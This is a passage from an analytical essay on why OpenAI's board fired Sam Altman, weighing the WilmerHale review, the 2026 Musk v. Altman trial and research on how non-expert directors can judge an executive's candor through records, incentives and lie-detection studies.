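The directors' quarrels with Altman surely made them readier to believe the worst of him, but they don't account for everything. WilmerHale's reference to a "breakdown in the relationship" suggests a personal falling-out, and so does the timing, since the directors fired Altman soon after he tried to get Toner off the board over her paper. Sutskever had wanted him gone for at least a year. But some of the complaints go back to 2022, well before Toner's paper, and Murati described the same kind of behavior although she wanted Altman to stay.

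The first evidence that the board fired Altman over a loss of oversight is its statement that his lack of candor was "hindering" its ability to do its job. The directors wrote this before there was any public controversy, and WilmerHale accepted it as accurate. Toner and McCauley have given the same explanation since.

Farrow and Marantz also report that when Altman became chief executive, he privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both asked him to. The directors were alarmed to learn, in the reporters' words, that he had "essentially appointed his own shadow board". Altman disputes the description of the deal, and Brockman says it was informal and "purely altruistic", but all three men confirmed that it existed, according to the passage thezvi reprints. Choosing and dismissing the chief executive is a board's most important power, and if the agreement had any force, Altman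 had given two colleagues a share of it without telling the board.

This explanation is also the most flattering to the directors, which is a reason to be cautious. WilmerHale found that they had hoped to ease "internal management challenges". That sounds more like Murati's complaint that Altman was setting executives against one another than a complaint about what directors could find out. The directors seem to have been worried about both.

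The suspicion that safety was the real issue comes from who the directors were. Shortly after Altman's return, IMD, a business school, pointed out that Sutskever, McCauley and Toner all had known concerns about AI's possible harms. Sutskever also had a grievance over computing power. Four people who worked on or closely with his Superalignment team told Farrow and Marantz that the team got between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's total, instead of the promised 20%.

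Altman doubts that the official explanation for his firing was complete. When Musk's lawyer brought up the phrase "consistently candid" at the trial, Altman answered, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). The article doesn't include any theory of what the other reasons were. His doubts are in some tension with the WilmerHale review, which OpenAI's leaders cite in his favor and which found that the board had stated its reasons accurately, though an accurate list of reasons could still be incomplete.

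The best evidence against a hidden disagreement over safety comes from Emmett Shear, a former executive at the streaming service Twitch. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* reports that the directors replaced Murati with him as interim chief executive on Sunday night, two days after the firing, and sent staff a memo that same night standing by their decision. The next morning Shear (2023) posted that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. The directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", he wrote, and their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he wasn't "crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercializing OpenAI's models.

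Shear went on to call the board's reasoning "completely different", so it is a stretch to read the word "specific" as a hint of a more general disagreement, as some readers did. In a later interview, he said he didn't think Altman and the board differed significantly about how dangerous AI was or how soon powerful systems would arrive.

Shear did not witness the deliberations, so his statement is only as reliable as what the directors told him. But he was about to run the company for them, so he had a strong reason to find out whether they wanted it to stop selling its products. He also wrote the statement within three days of the firing, before anyone had hired WilmerHale.

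The directors' later decision to bring Altman back, made when almost all the staff threatened to leave, supports the same conclusion. Marcus argues that it showed they wanted the company to survive and saw no safety problem serious enough to justify ending it. Someone who believed that OpenAI was about to release a catastrophically dangerous model would have found that decision much harder.

Still, honesty and safety can't be completely separated, at least in Sutskever's case. He concluded that Altman's behavior "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the two *New Yorker* reporters, Marantz quotes him as saying that he didn't think Altman should "have his finger on the button". Sutskever seems to have thought that a dishonest chief executive was a danger in himself, whatever the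 state of the current models. His complaint about Altman's honesty could therefore be both sincere and a complaint about safety.

Farrow says in the same interview that people in the industry had not yet decided whether to hold AI executives to ordinary standards or to demand "an elevated level of integrity". The directors' answer could have affected how much dishonesty they would tolerate, even if they agreed with Altman about the technology.

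The loss of oversight is the explanation for the firing that best fits the evidence. It matches what the directors said at the time, what WilmerHale found and what Shear heard, and it can account for complaints as different as those about the Startup Fund and the GPT-4 features. It may not have been the whole motive of all four people who voted. Sutskever worked for Altman and disagreed with him about how to run research, so his reasons may have differed from those of D'Angelo, who has said much less in public than Toner and McCauley have.

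### No written report

WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed the people involved within months of the firing and probably know enough to say more about it. But according to Farrow and Marantz, the firm wrote no report and presented its findings orally. Many current and former employees told the reporters they were shocked at how little OpenAI had disclosed.

Altman, answering for OpenAI, told Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had received the briefings. A person the reporters describe as having direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie." That person is anonymous, and Altman was describing what he believed, so he may have been mistaken rather than lying. The directors could settle the matter by saying whether anyone briefed them.

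According to the summary, WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee several times, and the committee expressed its confidence in Altman "with knowledge of the review's findings". The summary includes no such claim about the three directors who joined the board that day, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. If they never heard the findings, they were responsible for overseeing Altman while knowing little more than the public did about why their predecessors had fired him. Some board members told the *New Yorker* that continuing questions about the integrity of the review could create "a need for another investigation".

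Critics also dispute how much WilmerHale investigated. thezvi calls the investigation "mostly fake". He reads the *New Yorker* article as showing that Taylor and Summers abandoned the broad inquiry they had promised and looked only at narrow claims of possible criminality. *An OA update*, a forum post from around the time the review ended, relays a different, secondhand claim that the inquiry covered only the firing and that the investigators did not offer witnesses confidentiality. If this is true, employees would have been describing Altman's conduct without confidentiality while he was once again running the company.

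OpenAI describes a wider scope than either of these. "Mostly fake" also seems too strong for a review that involved dozens of interviews and found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its powers. A pure whitewash would probably have been harder on the people who fired Altman. The better criticism is that nobody outside OpenAI can check the work. Taylor and Summers commissioned the review, received the findings and defended them in *The Economist*. Readers who want to know what WilmerHale concluded about Altman's candor have to rely on people who had already declared their confidence in him.

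### Why the *Musk v. Altman* verdict settled nothing

Many of the same witnesses testified under oath at the 2026 trial, where Altman's honesty was a major theme. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he said he typically did, though he had told the occasional lie. But the jurors never had to decide whether he had been candid with OpenAI's directors.

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that Musk's three claims had cutoff dates in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, and that the jurors found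 any harm to him had come before those dates. All three dates are earlier than the December 2022 meeting about GPT-4's features and more than a year before the firing. The jurors could reach their verdict without forming an opinion about what Altman told his directors.

A verdict on the merits would not have answered the question either. Goldman describes the issues as whether Altman and Brockman's communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, whether they had violated it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. Jurors might have weighed Altman's reputation for honesty in deciding whether to believe him on these issues, but they could have found for either side without deciding whether he misled the board about a safety review.

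Both sides claimed more than the result supports. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the jury's finding that Musk sued too late "confirms" the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but suing late doesn't show what Musk's motives were. Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", though the jury had not decided whether they had.

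Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That summer, International Business Times reported on an appeal already before the court from a different lawsuit, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers. According to the same report, Musk had still only vowed to appeal the May verdict. That appeal would be hard to win, because whether he sued in time is a question of fact and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. It would also begin with timing, and would not bring the courts closer to ruling on Altman's candor with his board.

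## Why might a director judge honesty instead of the risk itself?

A director with no technical training can understand every sentence of a report that concludes a new AI model is acceptably safe and still not know whether the conclusion is right. She can't rerun the tests or tell whether the testers looked for the right problems. She might therefore judge the chief executive's honesty instead, because she can find out whether anyone ran the tests and whether the executive told her the truth about it.

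### How a novice judges an expert

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or none she trusts, and has to decide before she could learn enough to form any. Goldman thought another philosopher, John Hardwig, went too far in describing a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. A novice can have her own reasons to think an expert's reasons are good, even if she doesn't understand them.

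Goldman discusses five ways a novice can look for reasons to trust one expert over another: follow their arguments, see how many other experts agree with each of them, check the two experts' credentials, ask whether either has a stake in the answer, and find out how often each has been right before.

He treats lying as one way an interest can make an expert less reliable, so honesty is not a separate item on his list. He points out that interests also distort opinions people hold sincerely. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap could arise even if no researcher lied. A director who is satisfied that a chief executive is sincere therefore still has to ask what he stands to gain from a release.

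Goldman suggests that a novice watching two experts debate may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and can take this as a sign, though not proof, of greater expertise. OpenAI's independent directors often couldn't make this kind of comparison on safety matters, because they had only management's account.

Asking more people helps only if they have an independent way of knowing. Suppose the chief executive tells the board that a review is complete, and a second manager agrees. By Goldman's reasoning, her agreement is evidence only if she would be more likely to agree when the review is complete than when it isn't. If she is repeating what the chief executive told her, she would agree either way, so the directors learn nothing from her or from any other manager who does the same. Murati asked Kwon what the lawyers had decided about GPT-4 Turbo. Kwon's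 knowledge did not come from Altman, so his one message was better evidence than agreement from any number of colleagues who were repeating Altman.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. She can't mark an expert's past answers if she doesn't know the subject, but he argues that some statements only an expert can assess today will be easy for anyone to assess later. Few people can work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right shows even people who can't follow her methods that she knows something.

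Predictions about catastrophic risk from AI rarely produce a track record that directors can use to judge them. If an executive says a model won't cause a catastrophe and it doesn't, he may have been right about the model or just lucky, because even a fairly dangerous model might do no great harm most of the time. If he is wrong, the directors find out only after the catastrophe has happened.

Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful about non-experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), she argues that citizens can judge whether trustworthy scientists have reached a consensus, using global warming as her example. Climate scientists have studied global warming in public for decades, but a board asking about an unreleased model has no such consensus to consult, because few outsiders will have seen the model.

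### What a non-expert can check

The directors could still build a record of whether simpler statements were true. Checking a process claim, which is about whether a safety step took place, may take persistence but rarely takes technical training. Toner checked one by asking for documents. Assessing an adequacy claim, which is about whether the step was good enough, usually takes an expert.

The best case for using candor as a proxy is that the same executive tells the directors about both process, which they can check, and risk, which they can't, often under the same pressure to release a product. If he has misreported process, they have reason to discount what he says about risk, where he is even less likely to get caught. Directors who ignore that record because it is only indirect evidence may have only his word to go on.

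The argument gives directors a better reason to lower their trust in an executive than to raise it. An executive who knows that directors can look up approvals may report them accurately but stay vague about everything else. An honest executive may also be wrong. Goldman imagines someone in a parked car with her eyes closed, listening to a man describe the passing traffic. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. He may not be lying, but he can't see the traffic. A chief executive can be in much the same position with a model that his own researchers don't fully understand.

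Using indirect evidence can also take some expertise. Someone has to decide which safety steps to ask about and whether a discrepancy is serious. A director who can't tell an important review from a formality may catch the executive in several trivial errors and miss a serious one.

### How much candor tells a board

A calculation with invented numbers shows what directors gain from a candid executive. Suppose a company's staff skip 20% of required safety reviews. The chief executive always reports a completed review truthfully. When staff have skipped one, he sometimes admits it and sometimes tells the board it took place. The directors know the 20% figure, but not which reviews staff skipped.

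Suppose that out of 1,000 releases, 800 get a review and 200 don't. If an executive falsely says that 5% of the skipped reviews were completed, he makes 10 false claims alongside 800 true ones. When he says a review is complete, the chance that staff skipped it is 10 in 810, or about 1.2%. If he does this for half of the skipped reviews, the chance rises to 100 in 900, or about 11%. If he does it for all of them, the chance is 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The directors would have assumed the same 20% if he had said nothing, so his claims give them no information, even though four out of five are true.

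Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm if staff review it first and a 6% chance if they don't. When the directors hear that the review is complete, they should estimate the chance of harm as 2% plus four percentage points times the chance that staff skipped the review.

| Share of skipped reviews he reports as complete | Chance that a "complete" review never happened | Estimated chance of harm after he claims completion | Harms per 1,000 releases if the board orders every review he admits is missing |
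|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 2.05% | 20.4 |
| 50% | 11% | 2.4% | 24 |
| 100% | 20% | 2.8% | 28 |

The chance that a claim of completion is false rises about sixteenfold from the first row to the last, but the estimated chance of harm rises by only three-quarters of a percentage point. A director who discovered that her chief executive routinely lied about reviews would be right to stop relying on his reports, but she shouldn't conclude from that alone that the next model was far more dangerous than she had thought.

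An executive's candor determines how far directors can rely on his reports, not how dangerous the technology is. If the board never acts on what it hears, 1,000 releases will cause an average of 28 serious harms however honest he is. His honesty can lower that number by letting the board act. The executive in the first row admits to 190 missing reviews. If the directors order those reviews, and late reviews work as well as prompt ones, they prevent between seven and eight harms. They prevent no harms under the executive in the last row, because he doesn't admit that any reviews are missing.

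In practice, directors don't know how often their chief executive makes false claims. Suppose they think he is equally likely to be someone who reports 5% of skipped reviews as complete or someone who reports 50%. They then investigate one skipped review, picked at random, and find that he reported it as complete. The 50% executive is ten times as likely to have done this, so the directors should now be about 91% sure that he is the one they have. Yet the chance they assign to the next "complete" review never having happened rises only from about 6% to about 10%, and their estimate of harm after such a claim rises from 2.26% to 2.41%. One proven lie can therefore reasonably change a director's opinion of an executive a great deal while barely changing her estimate of the danger.

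These results depend heavily on how much the reviews reduce harm. If a release is as likely to cause harm after a review as without one, the executive's candor about reviews shouldn't change the directors' estimate of harm. If releases without a review caused serious harm 30% of the time, instead of 6%, the estimate would range from about 2.3% to 7.6%, and a dishonest executive would be much more alarming. So a director who wants to use candor to judge danger has to know how well the reviews work, which is the sort of technical question she was using candor to avoid. At OpenAI the answer was far from clear, given Toner's description of making models as closer to alchemy than chemistry.

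The example also assumes that the executive conceals skipped reviews at random. If he mainly concealed skipped reviews of models that had worried his staff, his false claims would be stronger evidence of danger.

### Vague assurances and silence

Economists have studied what an informed person with a stake in a decision will tell the less informed person who has to make it. The results depend a good deal on whether the listener can verify what she hears, so they apply differently to adequacy claims and process claims.

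*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines what an informed person reports when the listener can't verify it. The paper shows that, under standard assumptions, he reports only a rough range in which the truth lies. His reports become more informative, in one sense, as the two people's preferences become more alike.

Suppose an executive privately knows a model's risk on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. The directors want the level of caution to match the score. The executive wants it to be 10 points lower, and each side minds a large departure from its preferred level much more than a small one. If the directors believed exact numbers, an executive who saw a score of 50 would report 40. If they expected this and added 10 to whatever he said, he would report 30, and before long the directors could learn nothing from his numbers.

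Directors can still believe a cruder report. Say the executive calls scores below 70 "low" and scores above 70 "high". Directors who hear "low" choose a caution level of 35, the middle of that range, and directors who hear "high" choose 85. An executive who sees exactly 70 would like a level of 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85, so either word suits him equally. He prefers to say "low" at any score below 70 and "high" at any score above it, so he has no incentive to misreport, but directors who hear "low" learn only that the score is between 0 and 70. If he wanted 25 points less caution than the directors did, they couldn't believe even this report and could learn nothing from him.

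The directors understand how this executive uses the words, so he isn't deceiving anyone. But his reports would still be little help to a board that needed to tell a 20 from a 65. The problem is that he and the directors want different things, and being more honest wouldn't necessarily fix that. When a chief executive says that testing was "sufficient", directors should probably think as hard about his incentives as about his honesty.

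The theory is more encouraging for verifiable facts. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published studies of the opposite case, in which, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts it, people "can withhold information but not lie". Grossman wrote about product quality and warranties. Milgrom returned to the subject in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008), which examines how sellers use verifiable information to persuade buyers.

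The argument is that directors can infer bad news from an executive's silence. Suppose a safety review ends in a grade from 1 to 5, and the chief executive can hand over the report or withhold it. If the directors took silence to mean an average grade of 3, an executive with a 4 or a 5 would hand over the report. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so an executive with a 3 would hand it over too. With only 1 and 2 left, an executive with a 2 would have reason to show it rather than let the directors suspect a 1. He therefore hides only the worst grade, and the directors know what he is hiding. On this reasoning, a board doesn't need a candid executive, because it can ask for the report and assume the worst if it doesn't arrive.

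Directors can draw conclusions from an executive's silence only if they know there is something to disclose. OpenAI's board could not conclude anything from Altman's silence about the test in India because the directors didn't know there had been a test. They also need to know that the executive has the information, and it is still unclear when Altman learned of the test. Most of an executive's silences are innocent, because he knows thousands of things about the company and has limited time with the board. If directors treated every omission as bad news, they would usually be wrong, and he might respond by sending them more documents than they could read.

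Real executives can also lie about facts that are verifiable in principle. A false claim that a panel has approved a feature can mislead directors until somebody asks for the paperwork. An executive who truthfully volunteers what the directors need to know spares them from guessing what to ask for. Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning therefore supports asking for documents, but it doesn't make candor unnecessary.

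Crawford and Sobel's assumptions don't hold in a boardroom either, mostly to the directors' advantage. In their model, the executive would speak once, and lying would affect him only through the board's decision. A real chief executive may deal with the same directors for years. They will eventually learn whether some of what he told them was true, and they can fire him. He may also dislike lying. But the model also assumes the directors know how far his preferences differ from theirs, which a real board may badly misjudge.

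An executive may be candid because his conscience deters him from lying or because he fears losing his job. Directors can't do much about his conscience after they have hired him, but they can deter lying by showing that they will dismiss an executive who does it. That gives them a reason to act on a lie even if it concealed nothing dangerous.

### Dishonesty as a reason in itself

A board might also dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty without treating it as evidence about anything else. An airline would fire a pilot who signed a preflight checklist he hadn't gone through, even if the plane landed safely, and it wouldn't first work out how much he had raised the chance of a crash.

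Schizer, the nonprofit expert, made this kind of argument to the jury in May 2026. Before the jurors came in, Gonzalez Rogers had warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026). Schizer didn't need to discuss those risks, because he testified about what a nonprofit's board should expect from the people who run the nonprofit.

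He testified that a board could not accept an unreviewed release of GPT-4 Turbo, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety is a core part of OpenAI's mission. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to TechCrunch. He also told the jury that it was unacceptable for Altman to fail to give the board complete and reliable information, and that a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission, The Mendocino Voice reported.

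Schizer was answering based on facts that Musk's lawyer, Molo, had asked him to assume, and his answer about GPT-4 Turbo addressed a worse case than the one Murati described. His point about complete and reliable information applies better to the allegations about the GPT-4 features and the India test, which concern what Altman told the directors. Altman maintains that he is honest.

Musk's side paid Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he estimated that he had received between $300,000 and $375,000 by the time he testified, which is a good reason for caution. But he also said he had never testified as an expert before, so he wasn't protecting a reputation as a reliable witness for hire, a common source of bias according to Goldman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists Daniel Hemel, Peter Frumkin and John Coates as the defense's experts on nonprofit law and philanthropy, and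 reports that some of their proposed testimony rebutted Schizer's.

On cross-examination, Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, suggested that Schizer wasn't qualified because he knew nothing about AI technology and couldn't value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he didn't need to know about AI to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. Jackson's main point was about money. He noted that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission that OpenAI couldn't afford to pursue. Schizer answered that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. The exchange about money concerned his criticism of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and didn't address his argument about honesty.

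Jackson's first objection could also apply to Toner and McCauley, and Schizer's reply is about as good a defense of them as anyone has offered. A director doesn't need to understand a model to know that a chief executive shouldn't tell his board a review has taken place when it hasn't. But the reply works better for false statements than for omissions, because to decide whether an executive should have mentioned something, a director has to know whether it was important, and with AI that can be partly a technical question.

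Schizer was describing customary practice, but officers also have a legal duty to keep the people they work for informed. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, says that such people must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that are material to their duties or that the person or organization they act for would want to have. Delaware, whose corporate law governs OpenAI's nonprofit, holds officers to the same fiduciary duties as directors. In a January 2023 ruling about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that those duties require officers to report serious warning signs to the people above them.

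An officer who withholds a material fact can breach this duty even if no harm follows, so the law doesn't require directors to prove that a product was dangerous before they object. But the duty doesn't require an officer to tell them everything. The board probably would have wanted to hear about the test in India, while the launch of ChatGPT is a harder case. No court has ruled on whether Altman met this duty in either instance.

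Even if he didn't, the directors would have had a choice about what to do. Schizer's argument gives a board grounds to dismiss a dishonest executive without measuring any danger, but it doesn't establish how much dishonesty is too much or whether the executive's replacement would run the company more safely. An airline can be strict about checklists because it has other pilots to replace those who skip them. Murati, who had caught the false statement about the lawyers, still thought OpenAI was better off with Altman in charge.

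## Can directors without technical training recognise a lack of candor?

Directors who know nothing about machine learning can recognize a lack of candor, mostly by comparing what an executive told them with documents and other people's accounts. They learn very little by watching him speak. Technical training would help them judge whether a safety test was good enough, but it wouldn't prevent most mistakes in judging someone's honesty.

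### Judging by manner

Musk's lawyer, Molo, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government. An honest man or a practiced liar might have said that, so jurors could learn something from the answer only by watching how he gave it.

Most people are bad at recognising a lack of candor. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 statements from 16 strangers. Each statement lasted just under a minute, and usually half were lies. The judges had no lie detectors, no training from the researchers and no way to check what they heard.

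On average, people judging whether others were lying were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, so they were mostly just more suspicious.

Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that the chief executive is lying to her about something, and she is as good a judge as the average person in these studies. Out of 1,000 such statements, 200 would be lies, and she would spot 94 of them. She would also disbelieve 312 of the 800 true ones. If he seems dishonest to her, the chance that he is lying is therefore 94 in 406, or about 23%. If he seems honest, it is about 18%. Both figures are close to her original 20%, so her impression of him adds little information.

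Even if three directors independently concluded that he was lying, the chance that he was would still be only about 30%. Directors watching the same man wouldn't form independent opinions anyway, because some people look less honest than others. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018) reviews a large analysis which found that judges barely differ in their ability to detect lies, and differ less in this than speakers do in how credible they seem. A board therefore can't solve the problem by relying on its shrewdest judge of character.

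Recruiting a former detective would not help much either. People whose work should give them practice at detecting lies, such as police officers and judges, are right about 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for novices, according to figures in *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection*.

People have a real but small ability to detect lies. In *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (2019), the deception researcher Timothy Levine warns against making too much of experiments in which judges rate honesty on a scale instead of choosing between "lie" and "truth". Judges in these experiments rate truths higher than lies on average, and some researchers have concluded that people can detect lies after all. But the 54% figure was already evidence of a small ability, because it beats chance by far more than luck would explain.

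Directors may have known the chief executive for years, whereas Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judge and the speaker already knew each other. Some judges had at least seen the speaker before, and in direct comparisons they were right 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who had not. But judges were also more inclined to believe familiar speakers, so directors who like the chief executive could miss lies a stranger would have noticed.

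An executive also has more at stake than a student in an experiment. Judges who watched speakers on silent video believed 54% of those with no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% of those who had one. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people who fear disbelief start to look like the popular idea of a liar, so an honest chief executive who knows his job depends on the meeting might look less honest. In experiments that varied the stakes, lies were slightly easier to tell from truths when the speaker was motivated. But they were slightly harder to tell apart in experiments on preparation when the speaker had planned what to say, as executives usually do before a board meeting.

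The best evidence that directors might do better comes from an earlier review by Mattson and colleagues, which covered seven studies of deception in organizations. Judges in those studies rated truths as more honest than lies by a margin more than twice as large as the one Bond and DePaulo found across all settings. But seven studies aren't many, and early reviews in other areas also reported much larger effects than Bond and DePaulo's later, larger review.

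People may be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, such as fidgeting, or because liars give off few signs. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond compare these explanations in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011). Researchers have examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most were unrelated to it and the rest only weakly related. That favors the second explanation and suggests that training directors in body language would waste their time.

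An executive's choice of words may reveal a little about their candor. In *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (2012), the accounting researchers David Larcker and Anastasia Zakolyukina analyzed transcripts of calls in which chief executives and finance chiefs discussed quarterly results with investors. They treated a call as deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to its accounts. Statistical models that counted different kinds of words identified the deceptive calls somewhat better than chance. Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety. But honest executives with good news talk that way too, so a board wouldn't want to fire someone for it. The researchers could identify the deceptive calls only because the companies had later corrected their figures.

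### Checking what he said

Most people catch liars through something they find out afterward. When Levine and several colleagues asked people to describe a lie they had discovered, most said they had heard about it from someone else, found physical evidence or got a confession. Few had noticed it in the liar's behavior at the time.

Levine argues that people believe what they hear by default, which usually serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. *In their own words*, a 2023 article about victims and near victims of fraud, makes the related point that people need a noticeable cue before they become suspicious. A competent executive's false statement about a safety review sounds exactly like a true one, so directors who wait until something seems wrong will check very little.

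Checking an executive's statements against records is far more informative than watching his face. Suppose the records would expose 90% of his lies about reviews, while missing or muddled paperwork would make 2% of his true statements look false. In the earlier example, the records would contradict 180 of the 200 lies and appear to contradict 16 of the 800 true statements. A director who started with a 20% suspicion and found a contradiction should now be about 92% sure that something was wrong. If the records matched, her suspicion should fall to about 2.5%. These percentages are invented, and chaotic records would give worse results, but the records would have to be terrible to be as uninformative as the executive's manner.

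Even then, she would know only that the statement was false, not whether it was a lie. The experimenters knew which statements were lies because they had asked people to lie, but a document can't show what the executive believed.

*Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* points out that police and jurors sometimes have to judge honesty from an interview alone because no outside evidence exists. Directors rarely have to do this, because a company's staff write messages, agendas and approvals all day and its executives talk to each other.

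Toner testified that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted, according to The Ringer (2026). If she is right, any director could detect this kind of falsehood by asking the other person what he or she had said. That person might give an embarrassed or self-serving answer, but the director wouldn't need to understand how a language model works to notice that the two accounts conflict.

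### What it takes to check a safety statement

A chief executive's statements about safety vary a good deal in how much a lay director can check.

| What the executive says | What would settle it | What the director needs |
|---|---|---|
| "The safety panel reviewed this model." | The panel's agenda and minutes, or the account of someone who was there | Access to documents and people |
| "The panel approved it on 3 March." | A dated approval that identifies the version | Access, and perhaps help in matching versions |
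| "The testing was adequate." | A comparison of the tests with the ways the model could cause harm | Experts, who may disagree |
| "The results mean we can release it." | An estimate of the remaining risk, and a decision about how much risk to accept | Experts for the estimate, but not for the whole decision |

Directors may need technical help even to check claims about process, such as whether a review happened or who approved what and when. If engineers change a model after the panel approves it but keep the same name, a director could find a genuine approval for a version the company is no longer releasing. An engineer could quickly tell her whether the approved version is the same as the one being released.

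Claims about whether a model's tests were adequate and what their results imply are adequacy claims. But the decision to release the model isn't purely technical. An expert might estimate that a release has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, yet be no better qualified than the directors to decide whether that risk is too high. A chief executive who presents the whole decision as technical takes away the part that belongs to the board.

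Zilis, the former director, gave an example from outside AI safety. According to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she testified that she had been concerned about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company that didn't yet have an official product. Altman and Brockman, two of OpenAI's leaders, had both invested in Helion and stood to gain from the deal. Any director could see why that mattered, even without the physics training to judge whether Helion's technology would work.

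Experts struggle with adequacy too, which is why Toner compared making AI models to alchemy. Elizabeth Lopatto, covering the testimony on 6 May, paraphrased this as meaning that there is no clear-cut way to test for safety, because developers are throwing things together to see what happens. Toner may have meant something milder. Toner isn't an engineer either, but some technical people make similar comparisons. VentureBeat reported that Sutskever had called deep learning, the method behind these models, alchemy. Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, prefers to compare it to growing tomatoes. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), he points out that a gardener can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works.

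Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the comparison with alchemy and complained about people who "readily dismiss bona fide engineering". He has a point, because a company can learn a lot about a model by testing it, even if nobody can explain its behavior from first principles. Doctors could likewise tell that aspirin relieved pain decades before anyone knew how it worked. But people who test a drug for pain relief know what to look for, while people who test a new AI model for danger have to guess. A model may do well on every test and then cause harm in a way that nobody thought to test for.

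An expert can therefore help a board more by finding faults in a test than by vouching for it. If a company claims that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon, but its testers asked only three questions, all in English, a biologist can quickly say that this wasn't enough. She would have much more trouble saying that 3,000 questions were. When an expert calls a test adequate, a director should ask what the expert would have needed to see to call it inadequate.

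### How boards misjudge executives

Sutskever's technical expertise didn't stop him from making one of the most common mistakes in judging honesty, relying too heavily on one source, Murati. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he testified. He also passed on something she had told him about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, and never asked Brockman about it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

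Murati's main claim about GPT-4 Turbo later held up well. The method was still flawed, because the directors would have received the same memo if she had misunderstood everything. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever what the board had been inexperienced in, he answered "board matters". This suggests that an experienced director of a hospital or a bank might have been more useful to the board in November 2023 than a second machine-learning researcher.

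People who bring a board evidence against a chief executive often want something, perhaps his job, his removal or revenge. A motive doesn't make an accusation false, and a rival may be the only person who cares enough to collect the evidence. A director can assume the accuser is being unfair and ask what evidence would remain. She could still rely on Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo, since Kwon, not Sutskever, wrote it, but she would have to set aside Sutskever's description of the episode as "lying", which was his interpretation.

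Directors will find it harder to correct for what an accuser leaves out. Sutskever testified that he used the screenshots in his memo to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". Nobody had asked him for screenshots of Altman telling the truth. Suppose an executive makes 2,000 factual statements to colleagues in a year and honestly gets 1% of them wrong. Those 20 false statements would be enough to fill a damning memo. To tell this executive from a liar, directors need to know roughly how often he is right, or whether his mistakes all work in his favor.

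Small incidents can add up to a strong case if they come from separate sources. Suppose each of five incidents is twice as likely to come up if the chief executive is dishonest as if he is honest. A director who starts out 20% sure that he is dishonest should end up about 89% sure, though any one incident would take her only to 33%. But if all five come from one colleague who has misread him, they may deserve about as much weight as one incident. A long list feels equally persuasive in both cases, and a director can't tell them apart until she traces each incident back to the person who saw it.

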